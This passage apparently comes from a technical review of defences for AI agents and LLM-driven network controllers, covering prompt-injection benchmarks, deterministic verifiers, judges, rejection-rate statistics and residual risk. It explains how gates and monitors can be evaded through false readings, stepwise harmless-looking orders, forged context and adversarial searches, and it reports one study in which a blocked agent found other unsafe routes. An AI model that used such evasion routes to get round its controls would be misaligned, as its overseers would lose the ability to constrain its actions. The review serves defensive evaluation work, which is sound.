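There is little evidence on what each layer adds to a newer model. Anthropic published results for browser agents facing an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. The older safeguards therefore stopped about 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone, and the improved set stopped more than 80%.

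Zhao and colleagues stopped every tested attack on GPT-5.3-Codex by combining an input filter with an authorisation check that could block an action or refer it to a person. This result measures the filter, the check and the human reviewers together. The filter and check interrupted 1% of 899 ordinary tool calls. The team warns that it tailored the defence to its own benchmark.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports separate measurements for a related system, an assistant that reads logs and responds to security incidents. Improving the input filter raised the detection rate for planted instructions from 25.0% to 94.5%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless inputs. After the filter, code restricts the model to a fixed list of actions and builds the commands from templates. In a live exercise with three attack sequences, the model sometimes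 chose the wrong target or departed from the intended action, and this code caught both kinds of error before any command was sent.

### Where the gate gets its authority

*NetInjectBench* gives its gate a complete approval record that attackers cannot tamper with. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) tested a weaker arrangement, in which a language model writes the certificate that the gate checks. In 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous requests, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts, none of which led to a completed unsafe action. Most were accepted because the certificate or the draft had lost a limit stated in the request.

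In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn a bank's written policy into rules, checked the rules for defects with ordinary software, and enforced them with code. They compared this defence with Progent, which also enforces its policies with code but has a language model write a new one for each user request. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, with gemma-4-26B as the agent, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without a defence, 5.6% with Progent and never with NOMOS.

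Most of Progent's failures came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which name no account. A policy based on such a request cannot specify the right recipient, so the attacker's account number passed. NOMOS allowed payments only to recipients named by the user or listed in the transaction history. In eight of 288 cases, the agent still diverted a payment to someone already in the history, which the policy permits.

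The rule also blocked some legitimate payments. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in the bill, NOMOS refused the genuine number as well as the forged one. The agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, although with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the drop in task completion across AgentDojo to legitimate tasks whose targets the agent discovers by reading.

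In daily work, an engineer might ask the assistant to reset "the port mentioned in the ticket". A gate that accepted only ports named in the request or in an approved record would refuse, even if the ticket was genuine. *NetInjectBench*'s approved changes do not include this case, because each comes with a record that already names the device and the patch. The gate's perfect score on them shows only that it can recognise a complete approval.

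## Whether a verifier can stop a valid instruction that does harm

A deterministic verifier enforces only what its rules express, so it may approve a harmful instruction that is well formed, feasible and within the sender's rights. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) makes this point about AI agents in general: "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness".

Izuazu and colleagues describe the same gap in existing intent-based systems, which they say can validate an intent's syntax and structure but cannot assess its integrity before enacting it.

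### An order to switch off 19 of 20 orbital planes

Li counts the order to disable 19 of the 20 orbital planes as a detected attack, although warnings about lost capacity do not block acceptance.

Li does not report what the system would have done after the warning, so what follows is inferred from the published rules. All 19 planes exist, and the order does not contradict itself. The 20 satellites in the last plane each link to their two neighbours in that plane, forming a ring, so the connectivity search should succeed. If the order does not specify any traffic, the eighth pass abstains, as it did on 128 proposals in the benchmark, and the conventional router takes over. Nothing would make the router reject the order, because the only hard constraints are the exclusions, which it meets by leaving 380 satellites off its map. On this reading, the system would apply the order and the network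 would lose 95% of its satellites.

Much smaller orders can also do serious damage. Li switched off randomly chosen planes and measured the share of packets that still arrived when Dijkstra's algorithm chose the routes. About 81% arrived with one plane off, 41% with two and 11% with ten. The share was 36% with 17 off, because the result depends heavily on which planes are missing. Two planes contain only 10% of the satellites, so an order to switch them off would trigger neither capacity warning. The connectivity search might still flag the order if the gaps split the network.

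### Writing the context into the rules

Defenders of verifiers can reply that the operator should write the missing context into the rules. In Li's system, for example, an operator could turn the capacity warning into a block unless an approved change request lists every plane. The operator could also attach a standing list of essential traffic, such as emergency calls, to every proposal. The eighth pass would then look for routes for that traffic and reject the order if the last plane could not provide them. Some harm would still be possible, because finding a route does not show that it has enough capacity, and Li's verifier abstains on capacity reservations.

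*Autonomy in Check* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier with more context of this kind. Its main example is a hospital ward where urgent alarms share a network with routine measurements. A program called the planner, which may be a language model, watches the traffic and proposes responses to possible attacks. The planner may propose throttling the alarms if it makes a mistake or an attacker deceives it, so a deterministic program called the governor checks every proposal before it takes effect.

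The planner can choose from only six typed intents, each with a fixed impact score. Monitoring traffic and asking a person for approval score 0, and returning to an earlier approved state scores 1. Limiting a device's data rate scores 2, and sending its traffic to a more powerful system for inspection scores 3. Isolating a non-critical device scores 4, the highest. The planner has no intent for isolating a critical device.

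If the governor approves a proposal, it signs a record of the time, the intent and a digital fingerprint of the data it relied on. A separate program checks the signature before changing any settings, and the planner has no direct access to those settings.

The governor approves only proposals that satisfy all five of its rules, which Ahmad and colleagues call invariants. The table shows how they apply to a proposal to limit the data rate of a routine temperature sensor. The readings are invented for illustration: the last approved change to the sensor was 0.8 seconds ago, the limit would leave 40 kilobits per second free for alarms, the threat severity is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.3.

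| Invariant | Condition for approval | The sensor proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The intent is one of the six and its parameters are valid | Passes, because the rate limit is above zero |
| Protected flows | scope ∩ protected flows = ∅, unless the intent requests approval or restores an earlier state | Passes, because the sensor sends no alarms |
| Resource reserve | headroom for protected traffic ≥ 6.4 kilobits per second | Passes, 40 ≥ 6.4 |
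| Cooldown | time now − time of last approved change to the same target ≥ 0.5 seconds | Passes, 0.8 ≥ 0.5 |
| Proportionality | impact ≤ max(1, 4 × severity × c) | Passes, 2 ≤ 2.4 |

The factor c in the last rule reduces the permitted impact when the readings are unreliable. It stays at 1 until uncertainty reaches 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0 at an uncertainty of 1. For the sensor, c is 1 and the permitted impact is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The governor would block isolation of the sensor, because isolation has an impact of 4. If uncertainty rose to 0.75, c would fall to 0.5 and the permitted impact to 1.2, so the governor would block even the rate limit. The planner could still request a person's approval for it.

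Ahmad and colleagues built a prototype with a Raspberry Pi, three small devices and an 8-billion-parameter language model as the planner. The governor rejected many of the model's proposals, including a rate limit of zero, a limit on a device that was sending alarms, and an isolation that the threat did not justify. At least 99% of its decisions took less than 0.13 milliseconds. The resource rule never rejected anything, because traffic stayed too light to test it. In normal operation, alarms arrived regularly with or without the governor. These results show that the governor causes little delay, but they do not establish how much harm it prevents.

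The protected-flow rule can also protect an attacker's traffic. Ahmad and colleagues assume that the attacker compromises only non-critical devices. If an attacker took over an alarm device, the rule would stop the governor from approving a limit on the device's traffic, and the planner would have to ask a person.

The governor also cannot correct a planner that does too little. Monitoring has an impact of 0, so it passes the proportionality rule however severe the threat is. If an attacker hides an attack from the planner, the planner may propose monitoring when it should isolate a device, and the governor would not reject the proposal.

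Someone also has to write the rules correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that this step is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Engineers who write the rules by hand avoid these translation errors, but they can only cover the harms they think of.

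### Why a single score cannot measure harm

Li's capacity thresholds measure damage by a single number, the share of satellites switched off, so they miss the loss of two very important orbital planes. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that any single score has a similar weakness, using an AI agent that controls a simulated power grid.

The grid starts with some of its lines overloaded, and the agent needs several actions to repair it. The strictest gate would allow only actions that clear every overload, which rules out intermediate steps. The agent repaired the grid in none of 120 attempts under this gate. A more practical gate adds up the overloads and allows any action that does not raise the total, perhaps with a small tolerance.

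Suppose two lines each have an overload of 10, and an action would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, so the gate allows the action even though the overload on one line has nearly doubled. SiLR's gate instead tries the action on a copy of the simulator and checks each line separately. It refuses any action that overloads a new line. For lines already overloaded, it requires:

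new overload ≤ max(1.05 × old overload, old overload + 0.001)

The limit for a line with an overload of 10 is 10.5, so the gate refuses to let it reach 19.

A better formula for the score would not solve the problem. For example, suppose one line has an overload of 2 and another has none in state A, while both have an overload of 0.9 in state B. Moving from A to B overloads a new line, and moving from B to A more than doubles the overload on the first line. A check on each line refuses both moves. A score gives each state a single number, and the gate allows the move from the higher number to the lower one, or both moves if the numbers are equal. Every score therefore allows at least one of these harmful moves, and adding a tolerance can only allow more.

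Zhou and colleagues then tested several gates on 42,410 unsafe actions in a grid with both overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits.

| What the gate checks | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|
| The total of all violations | 17,200 (40.6%) |
| The worst single violation | 17,663 (41.6%) |
| The number of violations, then their total | 22,729 (53.6%) |
| Whether any new component is in violation | 26,817 (63.2%) |
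| Each component separately, including how severe its violation is | 0 |

The gate that allowed 63.2% checked which components were in violation but not how badly, so it missed every action that made an existing violation worse. The percentages do not estimate how often a real attack would succeed, because the researchers assembled the set of actions to expose unsafe choices.

The agent could still repair the grid under the full check, so the check's zero did not come from blocking repairs. In the 120 attempts across 24 simpler scenarios with only overloaded lines, the agent succeeded every time with the full check, 113 times with the check for new violations and 96 times with the best gate based on a total.

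The same approach would suit a network controller that moves traffic between congested links. Total congestion could fall while the link to a hospital became unusable, so the verifier should check each important link. A strict check would also refuse some reasonable trade-offs, such as briefly overloading a backup link to relieve a main one. In 689 grid states with both kinds of violation, all chosen because a repair was possible, the team always found a sequence of actions that the full check would allow. Nobody has shown that the same holds for communication networks, so a controller would need a way to refer refused trade-offs to a person.

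### False readings and false approvals

A verifier that never reads the attacker's text can still depend on data the attacker controls. In one of SiLR's tests, the attacker could rewrite the model's instructions or add false readings to everything the model observed. None of the 60 attack episodes left the grid worse off than doing nothing would have, or produced a false report of recovery. The verifier calculated the overloads from the simulator, not from the false readings.

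However, Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the simulator. The grid in their experiment was also simulated, so the verifier's predictions exactly matched what happened next. A network verifier has to build its model from measurements, and false measurements can directly make its predictions wrong.

The governor has this problem because it takes severity and uncertainty from network measurements. When Ahmad and colleagues suppressed the alarm reports from two of the three devices, uncertainty rose to 0.6. This was a useful warning, but under the formula c is then 0.8, so the permitted impact cannot exceed 3.2 even at the maximum severity of 1. The governor would therefore block the isolation of any device, including one that was attacking the network.

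An attacker might do better by sending false readings that agree with one another. The governor's measure of uncertainty depends on how recent the readings are and whether different sources agree, so consistent false readings need not raise it. If they pushed severity to 1 while uncertainty stayed at 0.2, the permitted impact would be 4, and the governor could approve isolating an innocent device. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this attack, which would not work against a protected device.

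Signing the approval does not help here, because the signature proves that the governor approved the intent based on certain data, but not that the data were true.

Authorisation records have a similar weakness. Even if no attacker can alter them, a caller with a convincing story may persuade a manager to approve a harmful change. The record is then genuine, and a gate that compares the proposal with it will find that every detail matches. Requiring a second approver makes this harder, provided that person investigates the request independently.

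### Valid intents that use up the network

A verifier's information about the network can be wrong even if nobody falsifies a reading. In *Exploiting Intent-Flow State Vulnerabilities in Intent-Based Networking*, Yan, Kim and colleagues studied this problem in ONOS, one of the two controllers for which Hossain and Aljoby generated flow rules.

A switch can hold only a limited number of flow rules. Yan and colleagues found that when a switch's table is full, ONOS can report a new intent as installed while its rules are still waiting for space. The operator's screen shows a working connection, but no traffic gets through. The team demonstrated this on a small emulated network and told the ONOS developers. They also found that OpenDaylight, the other controller, does not update an intent's status when its flow rules change.

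This creates two problems for a verifier. First, if it relies on the controller's list of installed intents, it may approve a change because the list shows a backup connection that doesn't exist. Second, a series of valid intents could fill the switches' memory, even though each may be harmless on its own and properly authorised. The controller may still look healthy, because its own memory isn't running out.

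Yan and colleagues suggest continuously comparing each intent's status with the rules actually on the switches, marking an intent as failed if its rules wait too long, and giving priority to important intents when space runs short. A verifier could go further and count the rules a proposal needs before accepting it. The governor's resource reserve applies the same idea to bandwidth.

Flaws in the controller's software can also make a valid intent harmful. *INTENDER* (Kim, Ujcich and Tian, 2023) examined 186 reported bugs in the part of ONOS that handles intents. In 61% of them, the input was valid but the controller behaved wrongly. Eight involved an intent that interfered with an existing one, and three exhausted the controller's processor or memory. A verifier that checks the proposal against a correct model of the network would miss these bugs because the model does not contain them.

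*SPIDER* (2022) searches ONOS for performance flaws that a compromised network device could exploit by sending legitimate protocol messages. A verifier for operator intents does not check these messages, so the controller needs its own limits on how much work one device can cause.

### Changes that are harmless one at a time

Most verifiers check one change at a time. An insider in the satellite company could switch off one orbital plane each night, and each order would look like maintenance. If the verifier counted only the planes in the current order, it would never measure a loss above 5%. If it also counted the planes already off, it would issue its first capacity warning on the tenth night, but in Li's design this would be only a warning.

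Small tolerances can add up in the same way. SiLR lets each action increase an existing overload by 5%, to allow for an agent that cannot adjust the grid precisely. After eight such increases, an overload of 10 becomes:

10 × 1.05⁸ ≈ 14.8

After 32 increases it would be about 47.6. The rule against overloading new lines holds throughout, but the limit on severity becomes steadily weaker. The operator could prevent this by also comparing each result with the state at the start of the repair.

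The governor's half-second cooldown is one attempt to deal with sequences. It prevents an attacker from making the planner switch a device's settings back and forth very quickly, but it still allows two changes per second. Each change takes effect after a short gap, averaging 2.6 milliseconds in the prototype, and Ahmad and colleagues describe their protection against attacks timed to this gap as partial. The cooldown applies separately to each target, so it would not slow an attacker who moved from one device to the next.

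Dantas and colleagues found that checks made while an agent is running generally have this weakness. Their guarantees cover single actions or short sequences, but a plan can combine plausible steps into a disaster. In one study they describe, a system blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe routes. They caution that this finding comes from a single study and needs independent replication. The study did not involve networks, but it suggests that a model inside a controller may find a way round a rule even when nobody is attacking.

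### What a judge can add

If an engineer orders 19 planes turned off but the maintenance ticket describes a fault in one, a language-model judge that reads both could detect the mismatch. A rule could also catch it, but only if someone had thought to require that comparison.

Afoud and Wu run ordinary code before the judge, as Yang does in AgentTrust, but limit the judge to one question that code cannot answer. For a network controller, that question might be whether the stated reason for a change explains its size.

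Their pilot study provides little evidence that the judge helps. It consisted of 47 runs on question-answering tasks with a small model, and the code made eight of the nine corrections. The judge was also the model that had done the work. The result may reflect the tasks more than the value of judges, because a network order can pass every check in code and still have a harmful purpose.

A judge that flags a proposal could safely replace it with a request for human approval, which is already on the governor's list of intents. Such a request has an impact of 0, so it passes the proportionality rule at any level of uncertainty. If this were the only action the judge could take, a mistaken or manipulated judge could delay a change but could never approve one that the governor had refused. However, delay is itself harmful when the network is under attack, and an attacker might try to overwhelm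 the reviewers with requests.

A judge cannot correct for false data if it reads the same records as the verifier, and it cannot detect a motive that leaves no evidence.

Judges may be more useful for reviewing long sequences of changes, since the review can run overnight, when speed matters less. A judge could read a month's approved changes together and report that someone had been switching off one plane each night. An engineer could then investigate and add a limit on the total number of planes out of service, which the verifier would apply to the next order.

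## What a rejection rate measures

A rejection rate is the share of a specified set of intents or proposals that a specified component refuses. If a test contains 100 instructions, 30 of them hostile, a controller that rejects only the 30 hostile ones has a rejection rate of 30%, but so does a controller that rejects 30 of the 70 legitimate ones and accepts every hostile one. Separate rates for hostile and legitimate instructions, each with its own denominator, would distinguish the two controllers.

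| Rate | What to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Refusals by a named component | All the intents or proposals that component received |
| Unsafe acceptance rate | Harmful or infeasible test cases that end in an applied change | All harmful or infeasible test cases |
| False rejection rate | Legitimate intents that the system refuses | All legitimate intents |
| Abstention rate | Proposals that the verifier can neither certify nor refute | All proposals the verifier checks |

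If h is the hostile share of a test set, d the share of hostile intents refused (the detection rate) and f the false rejection rate, then:

rejection rate = h × d + (1 − h) × f

A tester can therefore raise the rejection rate of most systems by adding attacks to the test, without improving anything.

The attack results in *NetInjectBench* show that the block rate alone can be misleading. Putting markers around untrusted text prevented most of the unsafe actions, but its block rate was 0% because the model chose better actions and no later check refused any. The blanket ban on configuration changes blocked 77.5% of proposals, but it also refused every approved change. A ranking by block rate would place the markers level with no defence and the blanket ban far above both.

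Even a rate that sounds like a false rejection rate can have a different denominator. The benchmark's "overblocking rate" is the number of safe and useful proposals that a defence blocked, divided by all completed cases, including attacks. Pooling the 240 attack cases with the 30 approved changes would have given the blanket ban an overblocking rate of 11%, even though it refused every legitimate change. The researchers instead reported the approved changes separately, which gives a rate of 100%.

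### Three quarters or one twelfth

With no attack under way, the language-model planner tested by Ahmad and colleagues made 473 decisions. Of these, 422 never became structured intents. The model had mostly written prose or text that only resembled JSON, and the software treated this as a decision to do nothing. The other 51 went to the governor, which checks each intent against fixed safety rules. It approved 13 and rejected 38.

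The governor rejected 38 of the 51 intents it received, or 75%, but these rejections made up only 8% of the planner's 473 decisions. Only 13 decisions led to an approved intent. Most of the other 97% failed because of the model's own formatting, not because the governor rejected them.

Of the 38 rejected intents, 19 were malformed, five would have restricted devices that were sending alarms, and 14 were out of proportion to the threat. An ordinary format check would catch the malformed ones, though they could still be harmful. Excluding them, the governor's safety rules rejected 19 of 32 well-formed intents, or 59%. None of these figures is a detection rate, because nobody was attacking and the study has no independent labels of which intents would have done harm.

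Ahmad and colleagues report that, in the attack runs, the governor admitted 86.9% of "attack-induced structured intents" from a rule-based planner and 48.0% of those from the language-model planner. Readers can reconstruct the counts from the number of decisions in each run.

| Three attack runs combined | Rule-based planner | Language-model planner |
|---|---|---|
| Intents the governor checked | 1,223 | 344 |
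| Approved | 1,063 (86.9%) | 165 (48.0%) |
| Rejected | 160 | 179 |
| Sent by a test script, not the planner | 300 | 300 |
| Approved, leaving out the script's intents | 912 of 923 (98.8%) | 14 of 44 (32%) |

The governor rejected a similar number of intents in both columns, but the rule-based planner's denominator is more than three times as large. Most of that planner's intents were probably routine, since it sent about one per second during half an hour of normal operation and kept almost the same pace under attack. The planners still differ when the script's intents are excluded, because the governor refused about two thirds of the language model's own proposals. But it had refused three quarters of them when there was no attack, so the difference reflects the model's proposals more than resistance to attackers.

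In a test of rapid switching between settings, the script sent 300 intents at twice the rate allowed by the governor's half-second cooldown, and the governor rejected 149 of them. If an attacker sends intents at k times the permitted rate, the governor should reject a fraction of about 1 − 1/k. At ten times the permitted rate, it would reject about 90%, but as many changes per second would get through as at twice the rate, so the higher rejection rate would not indicate any gain in safety.

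### Verdicts on the satellite intents

Li reports 0% unsafe acceptance on 47 infeasible intents. The published counts divide the 240 intents in the benchmark as follows.

| Intents | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labelled infeasible in advance | 0 | 22 | 8 |
| 17 found infeasible by the verifier's eighth pass | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| 193 others, counted as feasible | 58 | 15 | 120 |
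| All 240 | 58 | 54 | 128 |

For the 30 labelled intents, the detection rate is 73% if abstentions count as misses and 100% if they are excluded. The reported unsafe acceptance rate of zero counts only ACCEPT verdicts, and Li does not report what the fallback router did with the eight abstained proposals. By the definition in the table of rates, the unsafe acceptance rate on these intents could be anywhere from 0 to 27% (8 in 30), depending on how many of the eight the router refused.

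The 17 additional intents are not independent evidence, because Li had designed their categories as feasible and moved them to the infeasible group when the eighth pass rejected them. Any intent the verifier accepted would have stayed in the feasible group. A separate program using Dijkstra's algorithm confirmed 29 of the eighth pass's 32 rejections, and the other three were borderline. This supports the rejections but does not show how many of the 120 abstentions in the group counted as feasible involved infeasible intents.

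In the timing data, 22 rejections came from the earlier passes and 32 from the eighth, which implies that the earlier passes made all the rejections in the labelled group. This is hard to reconcile with Li's statement that 72% of infeasible intents got through before the verifier had an eighth pass, unless the other passes or the test set also changed.

The 15 rejections in the last group are false rejections by the system as a whole, a rate of 7.8% (15 of 193). In each case, the operator's request was feasible, but the language model translated it with limits that were too tight. The verifier was right to reject the resulting proposals, apart from any borderline cases. A study of the verifier alone could exclude these rejections, but the operator would still have to retype all 15 requests.

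Retries also change the rejection rate. Li reports that 77.9% of intents passed the structural checks at the first attempt and 98.4% passed after up to three retries. Roughly a fifth of intents were therefore rejected at least once, but only about 2% were still rejected after the retries. Li attributes the 20.5-point difference to the retries, but the two percentages appear to have different denominators, because no whole number out of 193 gives 77.9% and none out of 240 gives 98.4%.

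### Safe outcomes that are not refusals

An attack can fail even if the system does not recognise it. The system may misunderstand the request, produce a command that fails, or hand the conversation to a person without explanation. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, counts such outcomes separately from explicit refusals. It tests a shop's customer-service agents against users who type persuasive requests. Such a user resembles a hostile operator more than an attack planted in a log does.

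In one scenario, a simulated customer returning a speaker asks for the refund as a new gift card, sent to an unapproved email address. If the agent refuses, the customer cites privacy, suggests that the shop's records are out of date, and claims that a supervisor already agreed. If the agent still refuses, the customer accepts a refund to a gift card already on the account, which the shop's policy allows.

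The researchers ran 153 attacks on each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and discarded a few in which the simulated customer did not follow its role. On average, 39.3% of attacks caused a failure and 58.7% ended in an explicit refusal. The remaining 2.1% ended safely without an explicit refusal, and this share was no higher than 4.6% for any model. Counting every safe outcome as a refusal would therefore change the rejection rate little in this test. It would change the rate much more in the governor's normal run, where 422 of 473 decisions led to no action because the model did not produce a usable intent.

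The 39.3% is not an unsafe acceptance rate either, because an agent that refuses the new gift card but also refuses the permitted refund fails by this measure. Hashemi Rad and colleagues chose this definition because they think an agent should be both safe and useful in the same conversation.

They also compared two defences. Tool-Guard uses code to check proposed actions against rules written from the shop's policy. Policy-Guard uses a language model to check each action against the policy and the conversation.

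| Measure | No defence | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-changing actions blocked during attacks | None | 5.0% to 25.0% | 20.7% to 57.5% |
| Record-changing actions blocked during legitimate tasks | None | 0% to 5.9% | 18.4% to 38.3% |
| Attacks that caused a failure | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Combined score | 54.7% | 63.3% | 56.8% |

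The ranges cover the six models, and the other figures are averages. The combined score weights explicit refusals by the share of matching legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Policy-Guard looks more than twice as strong as Tool-Guard when judged by the actions blocked during attacks. But its failure rate is only about one percentage point lower, and Tool-Guard has the better combined score.

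Some blocks during legitimate tasks were correct, because agents sometimes proposed forbidden actions in those tasks. But in 8.1% of the legitimate tasks, Policy-Guard never approved an action that the policy allowed. The first two rows also count actions rather than conversations, so an agent that keeps trying after a refusal adds to both the blocks and the total. One model proposed 92 record-changing actions during attacks under Tool-Guard and 135 under Policy-Guard.

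### What zero failures can show

A small test can produce a perfect score by luck. Li's verifier detected all 15 targeted attacks, but a verifier that missed one attack in ten would have a 21% chance of doing the same (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

The Wilson interval, which *NetInjectBench* uses, gives a range of true failure rates that are compatible with a result. It includes every rate p that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate:

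(observed rate − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) / n

Here n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no failures, the observed rate is 0 and the left side is p². Dividing both sides by p and multiplying by n gives:

n × p ≤ z² × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives the upper bound:

p ≤ z² / (n + z²)

Since z² is about 3.84, the bound for 15 cases is 3.84 / 18.84, or 20.4%.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound | Example |
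|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20.4% | Targeted attacks on the satellite system |
| 30 | 11.4% | Satellite intents labelled infeasible in advance |
| 47 | 7.6% | The same intents plus the 17 that the verifier found |
| 80 | 4.6% | *NetInjectBench* attack scenarios, each counted once |
| 240 | 1.6% | The same scenarios, counted once for each of three models |

Including the 17 circular cases makes the satellite result look more precise but adds no evidence about whether the verifier accepts infeasible intents. Even the 11.4% figure applies only to ACCEPT verdicts, because the outcomes of the eight abstentions are unknown.

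The gate in *NetInjectBench* rejected none of the 30 approved changes, which by the same formula is compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 11.4%. These 30 cases, too, are ten scenarios run on three models, and counting only the ten scenarios raises the upper bound to 27.8%.

The published bound of 1.58% for the gate's unsafe actions assumes that all 240 attack cases are independent, as the formula requires. However, the gate is deterministic, so if two models respond to a scenario with the same forbidden change, the second case adds no information. Counting each scenario once gives a more cautious bound of 4.6%.

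TACT-Bench has more repetition. Its 153 attacks are 17 scenarios in nine versions each, with different names and account details. Average failure rates range from 0% in some scenarios to 93% in another, so the nine versions tend to succeed or fail together. Claude Opus 4.8 has a failure rate of 28.2%, with a published interval of 21.6% to 35.9%. Hashemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge that this interval doesn't account for the grouping of attacks by scenario and that the real uncertainty is wider.

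An operator who wants an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate would need about 3,800 independent cases without a failure. The cases would also have to resemble the attacks the controller will face, which is much harder to achieve than collecting enough of them.

### When most rejections are false alarms

Suppose that one intent in 1,000 is hostile, and that a controller rejects 95% of hostile intents and 2% of legitimate ones. These figures are chosen for illustration. In 100,000 intents, the controller would reject:

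- 95 of the 100 hostile intents
- 1,998 of the 99,900 legitimate intents

Hostile intents would make up 95 / (95 + 1,998), or about 4.5%, of rejections. The controller would reject about 21 legitimate intents for every hostile one. In a test with equal numbers of hostile and legitimate intents, 97.9% of the same controller's rejections would be hostile. A reader who saw only the test result might expect nearly every rejection in daily use to be an attack.

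Even if the controller caught all 100 hostile intents, their share of rejections would rise only to 4.8%. For half of the rejected intents to be hostile, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095%, or roughly one legitimate intent in 1,050. Showing that a system meets that target would take about 4,000 independent legitimate intents with no false rejections.

The calculation matters most when a person reviews the rejections. A reviewer who finds that 21 out of 22 are harmless may start approving them without looking closely, and the controller's 95% detection rate would then overstate the share of attacks the whole system stops. Infeasible and badly translated requests add rejections unrelated to any attack, which makes the reviewer's task harder.

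### Searching for the worst valid input

A fixed test measures how a system handles cases chosen in advance, but an attacker can search for cases it handles badly. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) introduces LENS, a program that searches for such cases. Its main target was LMTE, which uses a language model to divide traffic among the paths of a wide-area network. LMTE's input is a table of traffic demands between pairs of sites, so the search involved no hostile instructions.

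LENS starts with a valid table and changes some of the demands. It then compares how much traffic LMTE routes with the most that any routing could carry. LENS uses the difference as a reward to learn which changes make LMTE perform worse. After each stage, it freezes the demands that contribute most to the difference and keeps adjusting the rest. It needs access only to LMTE's inputs and outputs, not the model's weights or code.

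LMTE had scored more than 99.5% accuracy on demands held back from training, but LENS found valid demands for which LMTE routed less traffic than the optimum, with a shortfall equal to 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. The optimum cannot carry more than the total capacity, because every unit of traffic uses at least one link. LMTE therefore routed at least 57.5% less traffic than the optimum on those demands.

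Some of those demands may have been unlike anything the network would see in practice. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the search, capping each demand and the total at the largest values in the training data. The shortfall fell to 15.4% of capacity, still far worse than the test score suggests. In a separate experiment on assigning computing jobs to graphics processors, the largest shortfall in the ordinary test was 4 units of throughput. LENS found a shortfall of more than 100 units using inputs close to the training data.

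These are the largest shortfalls from five runs of the search, so they do not measure how often such inputs would arise. The true worst case could also be worse than anything LENS found. With demands limited to the training range, the best ordinary search method found a shortfall only about a third as large as the one LENS found, so a search that finds no serious shortfall may be too weak to find one that exists.

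The same method could test a verifier by looking for the most damaging proposal it lets through. In the satellite system, a search could vary which satellites an order switches off and measure how much traffic still arrives. Recomputing the routes with Dijkstra's algorithm takes 142 milliseconds in Li's tests, so one computer could try about 25,000 orders an hour, which would be a far more severe test than 15 attacks written by hand.

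### What a published result should state

A useful report on a controller's defences would give counts instead of a single percentage, and would include:

- **The unit and the component.** State what refused the request, and whether the total counts instructions, proposals or repeated attempts.
- **The labels.** State who decided which cases were hostile, infeasible or legitimate, and whether they decided before running the check.
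- **Every outcome.** For each group, give the numbers accepted, rejected, abstained on and lost to unusable output. Say how many abstentions ended in an applied change.
- **The reasons for rejection.** Separate malformed proposals from those that broke a safety rule.
- **The independent cases.** Give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs, with an interval that allows for repetition.
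- **The cost to legitimate work.** Measure false rejections on realistic requests, and estimate the hostile share of rejections at several plausible attack rates.
- **The worst accepted case.** Describe the most damaging input that a search found, the limits on the search, and how many attempts it made.

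## How much risk remains after the checks

A check that misses one attack in 20 may be adequate for a network that nobody attacks and inadequate for one that attackers probe every day. Residual risk, the expected harm that remains after every check has acted, therefore depends on the number of attacks and the damage they do as well as on miss rates. For a controller with three layers of defence, a yearly estimate is:

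residual risk = N × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × D

N is the number of attack attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. The miss rate m₁ is the share of all attacks that pass the first layer, m₂ is the share of those that also pass the second, and m₃ is the share of attacks passing the first two layers that also pass the third. Published miss rates often come from tests in which a single layer faced every attack, so they can't be used as m₂ or m₃ without adjustment.

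### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. A controller faces 20 attacks a year, and each success costs $500,000 on average. When its owner tests each layer separately on all the attacks, the language model fails to refuse 20%, a second evaluator misses 10% and a deterministic verifier misses 5%. If the layers' errors were independent, the expected number of successes would be:

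20 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.02 per year

That is one success every 50 years, or an expected loss of $10,000 a year.

Now suppose that four of the 20 attacks look like routine work. They use ordinary wording, fill in every field correctly and stay within the sender's permissions. The model lets through 80% of these disguised attacks but only 5% of the 16 crude ones. The evaluator misses 40% of the disguised attacks and 2.5% of the crude ones. The verifier misses 25% of the disguised attacks and none of the crude ones. Each layer's overall miss rate is the same as before. The model, for example, lets through 3.2 disguised attacks and 0.8 crude ones, which is 20% of the total.

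| Attacks remaining per year | Independent errors | Shared errors: crude | Shared errors: disguised | Shared errors: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| After the language model | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| After the evaluator | 0.4 | 0.02 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| After the verifier | 0.02 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The expected number of successes is now 0.32 a year, or about one every three years, and the expected loss is $160,000. Multiplying the separate miss rates understated the risk by a factor of 16.

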